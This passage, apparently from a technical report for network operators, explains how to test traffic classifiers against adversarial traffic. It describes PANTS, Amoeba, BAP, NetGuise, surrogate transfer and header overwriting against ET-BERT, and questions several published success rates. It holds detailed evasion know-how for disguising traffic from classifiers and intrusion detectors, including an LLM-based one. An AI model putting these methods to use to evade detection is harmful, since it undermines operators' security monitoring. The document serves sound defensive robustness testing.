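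Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise against any use of addresses and ports. That may be too strict for an operator that will only use the classifier on its own network. In *ShortcutCatcher*, a random forest whose features included addresses scored 0.73 on the 120 websites with a random split and 0.69 on later traffic. Its score fell to 0.10 only in a separate test with simulated new addresses and clock values. An operator could reasonably keep addresses as a feature if accuracy drops little on later traffic, but should then include a change of server among the attacker's permitted changes.

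### The three public datasets behind the PANTS results

Jin and Apostolaki measured attack success rates on three public datasets, each split 80:20 at random. None of the three tasks has "gaming" as a label, so none of the results directly measures the risk to the fast route.

ISCXVPN2016 contains 8,577 flows, which a model must classify as VPN or non-VPN. Jin and Apostolaki's four models were 89% to 94% accurate, but 71% of the flows are non-VPN, so a model that always answered "non-VPN" would be 71% accurate. The dataset can be used to test whether small changes hide VPN use from models of this kind, but it represents current traffic poorly. Wickramasinghe and colleagues classed 98.9% of its sessions as unencrypted, whereas Google reported in October 2024 that over 93% of pages loaded in Chrome were encrypted. Their script looks for standard protocols such as TLS, which protects web pages,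 so it may have counted some tunnels with other encryption as unencrypted. Encryption can affect even a model that reads only sizes and timings, because it adds bytes and extra exchanges at the start of a connection.

Classifying the traffic in UTMobileNetTraffic2021 is closer to what an operator does. The dataset holds 7,134 flows from 18 mobile applications, including Dropbox, Google Drive and Facebook, and clean accuracy was 77% to 82%. Testing on a fifth of the flows gives about 1,427, or an average of 79 per application, which is too few to measure accuracy precisely for any one application. Many of the misclassifications may be harmless, since an operator would probably treat Dropbox and Google Drive alike.

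VCAML consists of 37,274 one-second samples from Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Cisco Webex. The models estimate the video resolution from 11 possible values and were 78% to 82% accurate. The dataset is useful to an operator that monitors call quality, but not to one that wants to identify applications. Jin and Apostolaki do not say whether the random split kept each call together. If it didn't, neighbouring seconds of the same call will be in both the training and test data. Adding delay to a live video call may also cause it to lower its resolution, in which case a model's changed estimate could be correct. A recording can't show whether the resolution would have changed.

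The datasets are still useful for checking a test installation. Jin and Apostolaki have published the data, code and trained models, so an operator can try to reproduce their results before testing its own classifier. The full set of experiments would take weeks on five machines, but their reduced version needs about 46 hours of computing.

### Ordinary variation and random changes

If an attack changes the labels of half the flows, the classifier may have a weakness that only a careful search can find, or it may mislabel flows whenever the network is busy. Two control tests can distinguish these cases.

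To establish a baseline, the operator should first run the unaltered test flows through the classifier and save each label. It should then calculate clean accuracy overall and by class, site and time of day. To assess attacks that disguise other traffic as gaming, it also needs the share of non-gaming traffic that the classifier labels "gaming" without an attack.

The first control repeats the test under ordinary network variation. The operator takes typical values for packet loss and jitter (variation in delay) from its monitoring data, then runs the same applications over a link that reproduces them. Deleting packets from a recording is a poor substitute because a real sender retransmits lost packets and often slows down. The classifier then receives only the late retransmission if the original packet was lost before the measurement point, or both copies if it was lost afterwards.

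The second control makes random changes as large as the attack's. For Jin and Apostolaki's end-host attacker, it uses the full allowance of delay, padding and injected packets in the direction the attacker controls, but chooses the positions and sizes at random.

The earlier download of 100 packets shows why this differs from an attack. Adding 20 dummy packets of 100 bytes each lowered its mean packet length below the 900-byte threshold. If the 20 packets instead have random lengths between 100 and 1,500 bytes, they average about 800 bytes and lower the flow's mean only from 1,000 bytes to about 967, so the label would almost never change.

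The control should use one random change per flow, or report the average over several. Trying many random changes and counting the flow if any of them changes its label would turn the control into a crude attack. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of changing the label, 100 attempts would change it for about 87% of flows.

The table gives invented results for three classifiers that look identical if the operator runs only the attack.

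| Correctly labelled flows that become mislabelled | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under ordinary loss and jitter | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| After one random change of the attack's size | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| After a deliberate search | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Classifier A is weak mainly against an attacker who chooses the changes carefully. Classifier B is unreliable even without an attacker, and its operator should probably start by training it on more varied traffic. Classifier C works adequately on current traffic, but an application update that starts padding packets could cause many errors.

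The operator should compare the random test and the attack flow by flow, because they may affect different flows. For the same reason, subtracting the second row from the third does not isolate the effect of the attack. If nearly all the flows that changed label in the random test also changed under attack, they probably lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. If many changed label only in the random test, the attack's search missed changes that were within its limits.

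## Generating valid adversarial traffic with access to the model

A tester with full access to a traffic classifier could look for weaknesses by changing the feature values directly and checking whether the label changes. This is quick, but it can produce combinations of values that no flow could have. The search adjusts each feature separately, so it may, for example, raise a flow's shortest gap between packets to 60 milliseconds and cut its longest to 50.

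Other inputs describe traffic that could exist but that the attacker could not produce. A flow that lasts 10 seconds at 50 packets per second contains 500 packets. If the search lowers the rate to 40 without changing the duration, the flow must contain 400 packets, which is impossible for an attacker who can only add packets. Jin and Apostolaki use both kinds of contradiction to explain why they search for packets and not just for feature values. A tester who counts such inputs as successful attacks will overstate the danger.

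### What makes an altered flow valid

An altered flow is realizable if it is a valid packet sequence and the attacker in the threat model could have produced it. The gaps of 60 and 50 milliseconds fail the first condition, and the 400 packets fail the second. A valid sequence must also follow protocol rules. For example, a TCP endpoint cannot acknowledge a packet before the other side has sent it.

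An altered flow is semantics-preserving if it still does its original job, so that its true label has not changed. A flow can meet one requirement without the other. A compromised router can hold every packet of a phone call for two seconds, but the call becomes useless. A download would still work if its packets arrived sooner than in the recording, but the router can't make that happen. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) point out in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* that a device on the path can hold a packet but cannot send it earlier.

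*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four kinds of constraint that anyone designing such an attack should state in advance. The paper's experiments altered Android malware, but the list also applies to traffic.

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make to the object itself. For traffic, these are the permitted changes in the threat model.
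- Preserved semantics are the behaviours that must survive the changes, together with the tests that check them.
- Plausibility means that the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Nobody inspects individual flows on the gaming route, so an operator could replace this with a check that the flow sets off no monitoring alarm.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives whatever happens to the object before it reaches the model. If a flow meter discards malformed packets, for instance, malformed dummy packets will not affect the features.

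These constraints make it hard to change one feature at a time. If an attacker pads a packet to raise the mean packet length, the total number of bytes and the bytes per second rise too. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. They may help or hinder the attack, and the tester usually can't tell which without generating the altered traffic and running the model on it.

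### Why restricting the features is not enough

A common compromise is to change feature values directly, but only those the attacker controls. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) applies this to intrusion detectors built on large language models, which read a written description of each flow's features. The paper classes packets sent by the attacker's machine as directly controllable, gap statistics for the whole flow as indirectly controllable, and the sizes of the server's replies as uncontrollable. The search may alter only the directly controllable features, which are 14 of the 25 in one of the five datasets.

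Li reports that 0% of the resulting inputs violate the constraint and says this is true "by construction". The figure confirms only that the program did not change the other features. Li acknowledges that the method does not require packet counts to be whole numbers, keep related features consistent or check that the attack still works.

Li measured the effect of the first omission on one dataset. Rounding counts to whole numbers made no measurable difference at the smallest budget. It reduced the attack success rate by 3.6% when each feature could move by 5% of its range, and by 22% to 26% at budgets of 15% or more. There is no similar measurement for the other two omissions, so the full overstatement of attack success could be larger.

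Freezing some features also creates contradictions. Eleven packets with a mean gap of 100 milliseconds take one second. If the search raises the count to 21 and the mean gap stays frozen, the flow must last two seconds, but the method does not change the duration to match.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) chooses the modifiable features differently. It lets 42 features change, including the flow's duration and its gap statistics, and freezes the server's responses and the protocol flags. It also translates its budgets into ordinary units. A typical feature can grow by a factor of about 1.9 at a budget of 0.2 and by a factor of 5 at 0.5, and the paper treats the 0.5 budget as a stress test, not a realistic attacker. Because each feature has a separate limit, the search can still double the number of packets while leaving the byte count and the mean packet length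 unchanged. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that its own five attacks have the same problem. It considers unrestricted changes reasonable for phishing pages, whose creators control most of the features, but not for network flows, where packet counts constrain the bytes per packet.

Li's feature-level success rate could underestimate or overestimate what real traffic could achieve. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists among the feature values, which comes close to making such a rate an upper limit. But their proof assumes that the limits on the features allow everything a real change could do. Li's limits don't, because an attacker who sends extra packets inevitably changes the gap statistics that Li holds fixed. The search therefore misses some real attacks.

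The reverse guarantee, that every feature-level attack has a real counterpart, holds only if the attacker can set the features to any combination the limits allow. This is roughly true of pixels in an image, but not of statistics calculated from the same packets.

### Proposing changes with and without gradients

A search over feature values is still a useful first step, because it shows which way the features need to move. The standard method is a form of the gradient-based search described earlier for images. It is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, and it keeps the changes within a fixed range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the step as

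*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here *x*ₜ is the input after *t* steps, *y* is the correct label and θ is the model's parameters. The loss *L* is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, and sgn keeps only the sign of each slope. Each feature with a non-zero slope therefore moves by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range.

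Suppose a flow has a mean gap of 20 milliseconds and a longest gap of 30, each feature may move by up to 6 milliseconds, and α is 2. If the loss rises with the mean and falls with the longest gap, three steps raise the mean to 26 and lower the longest gap to 24. A fourth step would exceed the 6-millisecond limit, so Π would undo it. The result stays within the limit, but no real flow can have a mean gap longer than its longest gap.

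The tester uses the formula as written when any wrong label will do. To get a particular label, such as "gaming", the tester replaces *y* with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to raise the model's score for "gaming".

PGD can get stuck on a minor peak of the loss, so testers start it from several random points in the permitted range and keep the best result. When Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of several images, the final losses were all similar. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, though they accept that isolated higher peaks may exist. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, so a tester working with traffic features should check how much extra restarts help.

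Random forests have no useful gradient, so *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates slopes from the model's outputs. It evaluates the model with one input value raised by a small amount *h*, then with it lowered by *h*. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2*h*, approximates the slope. *ZOO* uses these estimates to adjust a few values at a time.

Estimating the slopes this way takes two model evaluations per input value, which is a lot of computation for images. One of their test models takes 268,203 values, so a full set of slopes would need 536,406 evaluations. The application classifier that Jin and Apostolaki test with summary features takes 22 values and would need 44 evaluations.

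Chen and colleagues designed ZOO for neural networks, and using it on a random forest requires care in choosing *h*. If a tree tests whether the longest gap exceeds 33 milliseconds and the flow's longest gap is 30, an *h* of 1 compares 31 with 29. Both are below the threshold, so the estimated slope is zero. An *h* of 4 compares 34 with 26, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A forest with hundreds of trees has many thresholds, so the problem is less severe, but a tester who sees many zero slopes should try a larger *h* before calling the model robust.

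### How PANTS turns proposals into packets

PANTS combines these methods with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver either returns such values, proves that none exist ("UNSAT"), or runs out of time.

Jin and Apostolaki write four kinds of condition for the solver: how feature extraction computes each feature from the packets, what the attacker may change, what the network allows (for example, packets of at most 1,500 bytes), and what the flow needs to still serve its purpose. The conditions don't include the model, so the solver can find packets with certain features but can't determine how the model will label them.

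For each original flow, PANTS does the following.

1. It runs feature extraction on the flow.
2. It uses PGD or ZOO to propose feature values that the model mislabels.
3. It ranks the features by how far the proposal moves them, after putting them all on a common scale.
4. It takes the highest-ranked feature it has not yet tried, adds the proposed value to the conditions and asks the solver for packets.
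5. If the solver reports UNSAT, PANTS drops that request. Otherwise it keeps the request, runs feature extraction on the new packets and checks the model's label.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has tried a set number of features, *k*.

PANTS always keeps the conditions on the attacker, the network and the flow's purpose, and drops only proposed values that would have helped to mislead the model. It can still succeed because the model often mislabels a flow that matches only some of the proposed values. PANTS also does not strictly limit the initial proposal to a fixed range around the original features, because such a range suits images but doesn't describe what an attacker on a network can do.

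The ranking is a heuristic, because a feature that changed a lot may have had little effect on the label, and some features are harder than others to change with real packets. Jin and Apostolaki found that the success rate rose with *k* and then levelled off, and they suggest setting *k* to about half the number of features, or 11 for the application classifier. PANTS continues after its first success because it also collects varied examples for retraining. It can stop at the first success if the tester only needs to know whether a flow is vulnerable.

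When the classifier is a neural network that reads packet sequences, the proposed changes apply to individual packets, and the solver has no summary statistics to reproduce. It still has to enforce limits on the whole flow, such as the total delay.

### A three-packet example

Suppose three consecutive packets arrive 10, 30 and 20 milliseconds after the packet before each of them. The attacker may delay only packets 1 and 3, by a total of at most 20% of the 60 milliseconds, or 12 milliseconds. Let *a* be the delay added before packet 1 and *b* the delay added before packet 3. As in Jin and Apostolaki's own three-packet example, a delay lengthens the gap before that packet and moves all later packets back by the same amount. The permanent conditions are

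*a* ≥ 0, *b* ≥ 0 and *a* + *b* ≤ 12.

The original mean gap is 20 milliseconds and the longest is 30. PGD proposes raising the mean to 23 and the longest to 35. If the mean typically varies by 15 milliseconds and the longest gap by 10, the changes are 0.2 and 0.5 on the common scale, so PANTS tries the longest gap first.

For the longest gap to be 35 milliseconds, at least one gap must equal 35 and none may exceed it. The first gap would need a delay of 25 milliseconds and the third a delay of 15, both more than the allowed delay. The attacker can't change the second gap, which is 30. The solver returns UNSAT, and PANTS drops the request.

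For the mean to be 23, the three gaps must add up to 69, so that

(10 + *a*) + 30 + (20 + *b*) = 69, or *a* + *b* = 9.

This is within the allowance. The solver returns one solution out of many, and the table shows three of them, in milliseconds.

| Added before packet 1 | Added before packet 3 | New gaps | Mean | Longest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 19, 30, 20 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
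| 4 | 5 | 14, 30, 25 | 23 | 30 | 14 |
| 0 | 9 | 10, 30, 29 | 23 | 30 | 10 |

All three flows are realizable, but PANTS still has to check how the model labels them. The flow that the model mislabelled had a mean gap of 23 and a longest gap of 35, and none of these three has a longest gap of 35. If the model labels a flow "gaming" whenever the mean gap exceeds 22, all three succeed. If it does so only when the longest gap exceeds 33, they all fail. If it requires a mean above 22 and a shortest gap above 12, the first two succeed and the third fails, although the solver ranks all three equally.

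The check should use the operator's own feature extraction code, not the formulas written for the solver. If someone mistranslated a feature into a formula, the packets will have different features from those requested, and extracting the features again will reveal the error. This won't reveal a mistake in the conditions on the attacker, so a separate program should compare the altered flow with the original and add up the delay, padding and extra packets.

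The tester also has to reproduce how the classifier divides traffic over time. Many intrusion detectors compute features over fixed time windows, and Ennaji and colleagues exploit this by shifting packets just far enough to cross from one window into the next, which changes the features of both. One of the three public datasets described earlier consists of one-second samples of video calls, and a delay of up to 20% can push the last packets of a sample into the next second. An operator whose classifier uses time windows should alter the continuous recording and then divide it into windows again.

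### Shortcuts for long flows

Each packet adds variables to the problem, so the solver may run out of time. If it does, PANTS splits the flow evenly into chunks and solves each one separately. For a mean, median, minimum, maximum, standard deviation or rate, Jin and Apostolaki require every chunk to match the value requested for the whole flow. They divide a total, such as the duration, equally among the chunks. At this stage they ignore features that don't split neatly, such as the number of distinct packet lengths.

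These rules can exclude attacks that would work. To give a flow a maximum packet length of 1,400 bytes, the attacker needs only one packet of that length, but the rule for maximums requires one in every chunk. The rules do not create false successes, as long as PANTS reassembles the flow before checking the label. Jin and Apostolaki report that increasing the number of chunks from 10 to 20 changed the success rate by only 3%. Because both tests split the flow, this result does not measure how many attacks are lost by splitting it.

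Injected packets cause a larger problem, because the solver has to run once for each arrangement of them. If a flow has *n* packets and the attacker may inject up to *j*, the number of arrangements is the sum of C(*m* + *n*, *m*) for *m* from 0 to *j*, where C(*m* + *n*, *m*) counts the ways to place *m* packets among the original *n*. There are six arrangements for four packets and at most one injection, and about 3.5 × 10²² for 100 packets and at most 20 injections.

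PANTS therefore injects packets only at the end of a chunk. This matters most for classifiers that read only the start of a flow. If a flow of 400 packets is split into ten chunks, the first injected packet can come only after packet 40. A classifier that reads the first 30 packets would never read it, and injection would appear harmless in the test. An operator with such a classifier should use much shorter chunks at the start of the flow, or separately test a few arrangements with early injections.

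### How often PANTS succeeded

Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on the three public datasets described earlier, with four models for each. The random forest and small neural network take summary features as input, while the convolutional network and transformer take the lengths and directions of up to 400 packets and the gaps between them. Pairing each model and dataset with both the end-host and in-path attackers gives 24 combinations.

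The median attack success rate was 35.31% for PANTS, 19.57% for Amoeba and 10.31% for BAP, another method of altering traffic. BAP requires a model that is differentiable all the way from the label back to the packets, so Jin and Apostolaki ran it only on the convolutional network and the transformer. Its median therefore covers half as many combinations as the other two medians.

The rates were much higher for an end-host attacker against the application classifiers. PANTS succeeded on 81.12% of flows against the small neural network, 94.25% against the convolutional network and 99.80% against the transformer. An operator therefore can't take one published figure, such as the overall median, as typical. Any wrong label counts as a success in these rates, so a developer who needs a specific label would succeed less often.

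It is unclear how Jin and Apostolaki counted successes for the two highest figures. They describe the success rate as a share of all original flows, but clean accuracy on the application task was at most 82%, so the rate could not exceed 82% if only flows that the model first labelled correctly could count. Either the denominator excludes flows that the model already mislabelled, or some of those flows count as successful attacks, in which case part of the rate is ordinary error.

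Jin and Apostolaki's headline claim is that PANTS is "70% and 2x more likely in median" to find adversarial inputs than Amoeba and BAP. Neither number matches the medians above. PANTS's median of 35.31 is about 80% higher than Amoeba's 19.57 and 3.4 times BAP's 10.31. They probably calculated the advantage separately for each combination and then took the median of those results, which can differ from the ratio of the medians.

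The ratio of two methods' medians can differ greatly from the median of their case-by-case ratios. Suppose one method succeeds on 90%, 40% and 10% of flows in three cases, and another on 80%, 20% and 8%. The medians are 40% and 20%, so the first method looks twice as good. Case by case, its advantages are 12.5%, 100% and 25%, with a median of 25%. Both summaries are legitimate, but they measure different things. The single figure of 70% also does not show a substantial difference between attackers. PANTS's median advantage over Amoeba was 51% for the end-host attacker, while for the in-path attacker PANTS was twice as likely to succeed.

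PANTS gave more consistent results than Amoeba or BAP when Jin and Apostolaki repeated the tests. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.77 percentage points for PANTS, 3.12 for Amoeba and 2.61 for BAP. Against the application transformer, for example, PANTS ranged from 99.75% to 100%, while Amoeba ranged from 76.15% to 93.45%. This consistency helps an operator compare two versions of a classifier, because a three-point difference is probably real with PANTS but could easily be chance with Amoeba. However, a method can miss the same attacks every time, so consistency doesn't show that it finds them all.

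### Speed and computing cost

PANTS generated about 1.7 altered flows per second, compared with about 0.2 for Amoeba when Jin and Apostolaki averaged Amoeba's training time over the flows it generated. When the in-path attacker faced a model that reads summary features, PANTS generated only about 0.3 per second, because the altered flows had to meet many conditions and the attacker could make few changes to meet them. At those speeds, generating one altered flow for each of the roughly 1,427 test flows in the application dataset would take between 14 and 80 minutes. The search often generates several per test flow, so the actual time could be longer.

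The tests ran on ordinary servers with 20 processor cores and 192 gigabytes of memory each, and PANTS did not need graphics processors. It can process different flows and chunks in parallel. Most operators will probably spend more on staff time than on hardware, since someone has to write a formula for every feature the classifier uses and check it against the real code.

The published reduced experiments take 46 hours, about 25 of which are spent measuring success rates and speed. An operator that only wants to check its installation can run just this part, and can use a short trial script for a first attempt. The package leaves out Amoeba and BAP because they take a long time to train, so Jin and Apostolaki invite users to reproduce the results for PANTS but not the comparison with the other two.

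### What a failed search does not prove

An UNSAT result means only that no packets meet one particular set of conditions, so the flow may still be vulnerable. The three-packet example shows how PANTS can miss an attack even when every solver result is correct. Suppose PGD had proposed a mean gap of 23 milliseconds and a longest gap of 31, and PANTS had tried the mean first. The solver accepts the mean, which fixes the total delay at 9 milliseconds. A longest gap of 31 needs a delay of 11 before packet 3, so the solver reports UNSAT and PANTS drops that request.

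A longest gap of 31 milliseconds is possible on its own, because 11 is within the allowance of 12. If the model changes its label whenever the longest gap exceeds 30.5 milliseconds, a working attack exists. PANTS doesn't find it because it never retries the second request without the first. The solver might also have accepted slightly different values from the ones proposed. When the solver works on chunks, an UNSAT result may result only from the extra restrictions that splitting the flow adds.

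A timeout proves even less, since the solver has not established whether a solution exists. Timeouts also make the result depend on the hardware. Jin and Apostolaki name variations in processor speed and the random restarts of PGD as the two sources of randomness in PANTS. A slow or busy server could make a classifier look more robust than it is. An operator comparing two classifiers should test them on the same machine with the same time limit.

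In the remaining kind of failure, the flow is valid but keeps its original label. As the table of solutions showed, another flow that meets the same conditions might get a different label. The tester can get further solutions from the solver by adding a condition that excludes those already found.

The test record should therefore keep separate counts of flows where PANTS found an attack, flows where it found only valid packets with the original label, flows where every request was UNSAT, and flows affected by timeouts. If PANTS succeeds on 30% of flows and the solver times out on another 40% without finding an attack, it would be misleading to call the 70% without a successful attack resistant, because the search never finished for more than half of them.

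The tester can then repeat part of the test with a longer time limit, more restarts, a larger *k* or a different order of features. If the success rate rises noticeably, the first result was too low. If it stays the same, this search method probably won't find more adversarial traffic, though a different one may.

### Who decides whether a flow still does its job

A solver can verify that total delay is below 20%, but not whether 20% is acceptable. Pierazzi and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so they call an altered program equivalent to the original if it passes a chosen set of tests. A claim that an attack preserves semantics is therefore only as reliable as those tests. In PANTS, the tests are numerical limits on a recorded flow. Jin and Apostolaki did not run the altered traffic through the applications it came from.

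Who should judge whether altered traffic is still valid depends on the attack. When a developer disguises her own application, the operator can estimate whether her users would put up with the result from the delay at which similar services lose customers. When a compromised router alters other people's traffic, the team that handles service complaints has a better idea of what customers would notice. For malicious traffic, a security specialist has to confirm that the attack still achieves its purpose. Whoever decides should set the limits before seeing the results, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards to dismiss a successful attack if it is embarrassing.

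The operator also needs to check the limits against real applications. It can take a random sample of the successful flows, run the same applications in a laboratory and apply the same delays, padding and extra packets. It can then measure download times or call quality, and check whether the receiving program handles the added data.

A live application may also react to the changes, for example by slowing down or resending a delayed packet, which would make the resulting flow differ from the one the solver produced. The tester should record the laboratory traffic, run it through the classifier and count an attack as confirmed only if the application still works and the label is still wrong.

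Even a small sample can change the result considerably. If PANTS succeeds on 60% of flows, but 10 of 50 sampled successes fail in the laboratory, the best estimate of the valid success rate is 48%. The failures are also worth examining individually. If most of them are calls that broke up because one packet arrived very late, the threat model's limit on per-packet delay is missing or too high, and the tester should add or lower it and run the search again.

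## Testing without access to the model

An operator that buys its traffic classifier from a vendor usually sees the labels, and perhaps a confidence score, but not the model file or the feature extraction code. PANTS needs both the model and the code, so the operator can't run it on the product. The operator can still send altered flows through the product and read the labels, but it has to decide how to alter the flows. Random padding and delay are easy to try, but in the *NetGuise* experiments they produced the intended wrong label for fewer than 5% of flows on average.

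The table lists three more systematic methods.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it produces | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | Labelled traffic similar to what the product sees | Flows that mislead the surrogate, to try on the product | A low success rate may only mean that the surrogate is unlike the product |
| Learned policy | Many labels from the product | A program that alters flows, trained on the product's responses | Training is unstable, and the result depends on the number of queries |
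| Perturbation computed in advance | Labelled traffic and a surrogate | A fixed pattern of changes to apply to any flow | The pattern can't adapt to individual flows, so it misses many attacks |

### Surrogates and transfer

The tester trains a surrogate model on traffic with known labels, runs a white-box search such as PANTS against it, and sends the resulting flows through the product. This works only if the attacks transfer, meaning that flows altered to mislead the surrogate also mislead the product.

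Jin and Apostolaki measured transfer between their four application classifiers. For each pair, they kept only the flows that both models labelled correctly, so that the second model's ordinary errors would not count as transfer. They then used PANTS to find altered versions of these flows that misled the first model, and tested them on the second. Most success rates between different models were above 50%.

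An operator can't expect the same from a vendor's product. The experiment covered one task and the end-host attacker, and its conditions favoured transfer because all four models were trained on the same dataset and each shared its input type with another. A vendor has probably trained on different traffic and may use features that the operator wouldn't guess. Jin and Apostolaki say they did not design PANTS for testing without access to the model.

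A surrogate can even agree with the product on every ordinary flow and still poorly predict which altered flows the product will misclassify. In the earlier download example, suppose the surrogate's threshold for mean packet length is 900 bytes and the product's is 350. Adding 13 dummy packets to the download makes the surrogate misclassify it, but the mean is still about 896 bytes, so the product labels the flow correctly. With the thresholds swapped, the search has to add 261 dummy packets before the surrogate misclassifies the flow, and the product then misclassifies it too. A tester should therefore not stop at the smallest change that works on the surrogate. In this example, a larger change within the attacker's limits is more likely to transfer to the product.

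*NetGuise* gives some idea of how attack success falls as the target classifier becomes less like the surrogate. Its attacks are designed to produce a chosen wrong label without querying the target.

| How the target differs from the surrogate | Share of flows given the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|
| No difference (the target is the surrogate) | 93–94% |
| Same design, trained on other flows from the same dataset | 80–82% |
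| Trained on traffic from a different kind of network | 42–49% |
| Reads 50 packets instead of 30 | 44% |
| Reads 100 packets instead of 30 | 26% |
| Ignores packet sizes | 42% |

The last three rows are for VPN traffic and should be compared with the 82% for a target that uses 30 packets and all the features. The attack altered only the first 30 packets, so a target that uses more than 30 also receives unaltered traffic. The target that does not use packet sizes was much less accurate on ordinary traffic, with a macro-F1 of 0.62, so some of its 42% may be errors it would have made without the attack.

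An attack's success also depends on the surrogate used to develop it. Against one target, attacks developed on a transformer succeeded on 84.2% of video flows, while attacks developed on a recurrent network, which reads packets one at a time, succeeded on 72.6%. An operator should train at least two surrogates of different designs and try the attacks from each.

If the product mislabels an altered flow that is still valid, the weakness is real, even if the surrogate is crude. If few attacks transfer, the product may be robust, or the surrogate may be too different from the product. The operator can't tell which without trying other surrogates or another method.

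### Learning from the product's responses

Amoeba, published in 2023 as a way to get traffic past censors, uses reinforcement learning. A program alters the packets of a flow one by one, receives a reward when the classifier mislabels the flow, and gradually learns to favour the changes that earned rewards. It can delay, pad or split packets. Because it learns only from the classifier's responses, it works with any model and needs no knowledge of the features.

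The tester has to check Amoeba's output carefully. Jin and Apostolaki trained Amoeba to respect their limits on the whole flow, but note that it isn't guaranteed to do so on a new flow. In the comparison in *NetGuise*, about 79% of the flows Amoeba altered were valid. Jin and Apostolaki also suspect that Amoeba tends to exploit one weakness repeatedly instead of looking for others. The tester may therefore learn little from a high success rate about how many weaknesses the product has.

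The number of queries is often the main obstacle. A version of Amoeba that works on live traffic queries the classifier after every packet, but many products label each flow only once. To find out how such a product would respond after each of the first 30 packets, the tester would have to replay 30 shortened versions of the same flow, so a limit of 100 queries would cover only three flows.

### Changes computed in advance

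BAP, published in 2021, uses no queries. It trains a program against a surrogate to find a pattern of changes that misleads the model on many flows. The pattern might delay the third packet by 5 milliseconds and add 200 bytes to the seventh. The tester then applies the pattern to new flows without knowing anything about their later packets. A compromised router could do the same.

BAP can limit the change to each packet but not the total change to a flow, and Jin and Apostolaki attribute its low success rate in their tests to this. In *NetGuise*, only about 53% of the flows BAP altered were valid. BAP also relies on gradients, so its surrogate has to read packet sequences directly. It is useful mainly as a low-effort first test. If a fixed pattern often misleads the product, an attacker needs very little skill or information to exploit it.

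### The effect of hiding later packets

*NetGuise* (2026) is the main recent study to measure how much an attack depends on seeing packets before they arrive. Its method alters only the first 30 packets of a flow, by padding and delaying them.

1. It takes a recorded flow and a chosen wrong label, samples other flows that really have that label, and picks one as a reference. It prefers a reference that the original flow can come to resemble through padding and delay alone.
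2. A transformer compares the original with the reference and proposes padding and delay for each packet.
3. A final step scales the proposals to fit the limits, which are 30% extra bytes, 50% extra duration and 1,500 bytes per packet.

In the first step, the score for each possible reference is

score = 0.3 × size match + 0.3 × timing match + 0.4 × direction match.

The direction match is the share of packets that already travel in the same direction in the original and reference flows. It has the largest weight because the attacker can't change a packet's direction. The size and timing matches fall if matching the reference would require shorter packets, earlier arrivals, or more padding or delay than the limits allow. On VPN traffic, choosing references by this score instead of at random raised the success rate from 68.9% to 82.4%.

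The experiments compare two versions of the attack. One has access to all 30 packets before it alters the first. The other has access only to the packets that have arrived so far and can't revise a packet after sending it. The datasets include VANT, which contains VPN traffic from five types of service, and UTMobileNet, the mobile application dataset described earlier.

| Share of flows given the chosen wrong label | VANT | UTMobileNet |
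|---|---|---|
| All 30 packets visible, classifier decides after 30 | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Later packets hidden, mean over decisions after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Later packets hidden, classifier decides after 30 | at most 37.9% | 7.1% |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable, because the second includes classifiers that decide earlier. The third row shows that including them explains little of the gap.

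BAP is a useful check on the comparison because it never uses later packets, so hiding them should not affect it. On VANT, when the classifier decided after 30 packets, BAP succeeded on 18.5% of flows in the first test and 18.6% in the second. On UTMobileNet, its success rate fell from 22.2% to 7.3%. Something other than visibility probably changed between the two UTMobileNet tests, so the drop from 81.8% to 5.6% may exaggerate the effect of hiding packets. The VANT result is more convincing because BAP's success rate there barely changed.

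Even on VANT, a live attacker might exceed 33.2% by making better use of padding. The version that couldn't see later packets used almost all its permitted delay but added only 3% to the bytes, of the permitted 30%. An application's developer can plan her own packets, so her result would probably fall between the two versions' results, and a compromised router's would probably be closer to the lower one.

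Offline tests can greatly overstate live risk. An operator should test with both full and limited visibility and report the results separately, using the first to look for weaknesses and the second to judge what an attacker could do to live traffic.

The gap is smaller if any wrong label counts as a success. On VANT, the success rate then fell from 90.1% to 56.3%. These rates include flows that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway, and it probably mislabels more flows when it decides after only five packets.

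In one of *NetGuise*'s VANT pairings, the original packets average 218 bytes and the target service's packets average 685. Adding at most 30% more bytes can raise the original average to only about 283, yet 85.8% of these flows received the target label. That is possible, since a flow only has to cross the decision boundary. But *NetGuise* also claims that the altered packet sizes closely follow the target's, which the 30% limit should make impossible. An operator that repeats the experiment should measure the added bytes itself.

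### Classifiers that read packet contents

Some classifiers read each packet's bytes, even when most are encrypted, so a test that changes only sizes and timings may miss their main weakness. *Adversarial Pre-Padding* (Jing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers of this kind, mainly ET-BERT, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested.

Adding bytes to the end of a packet, the usual way to pad it, had almost no effect on ET-BERT, because the model can classify a packet from just the first 32 bytes of its input. Jing and colleagues instead overwrote parts of the TCP header, including the sequence number, and inserted bytes just before the packet's contents. These changes, 32 bytes in total, reduced accuracy on a VPN dataset from 99.43% to 25.68%.

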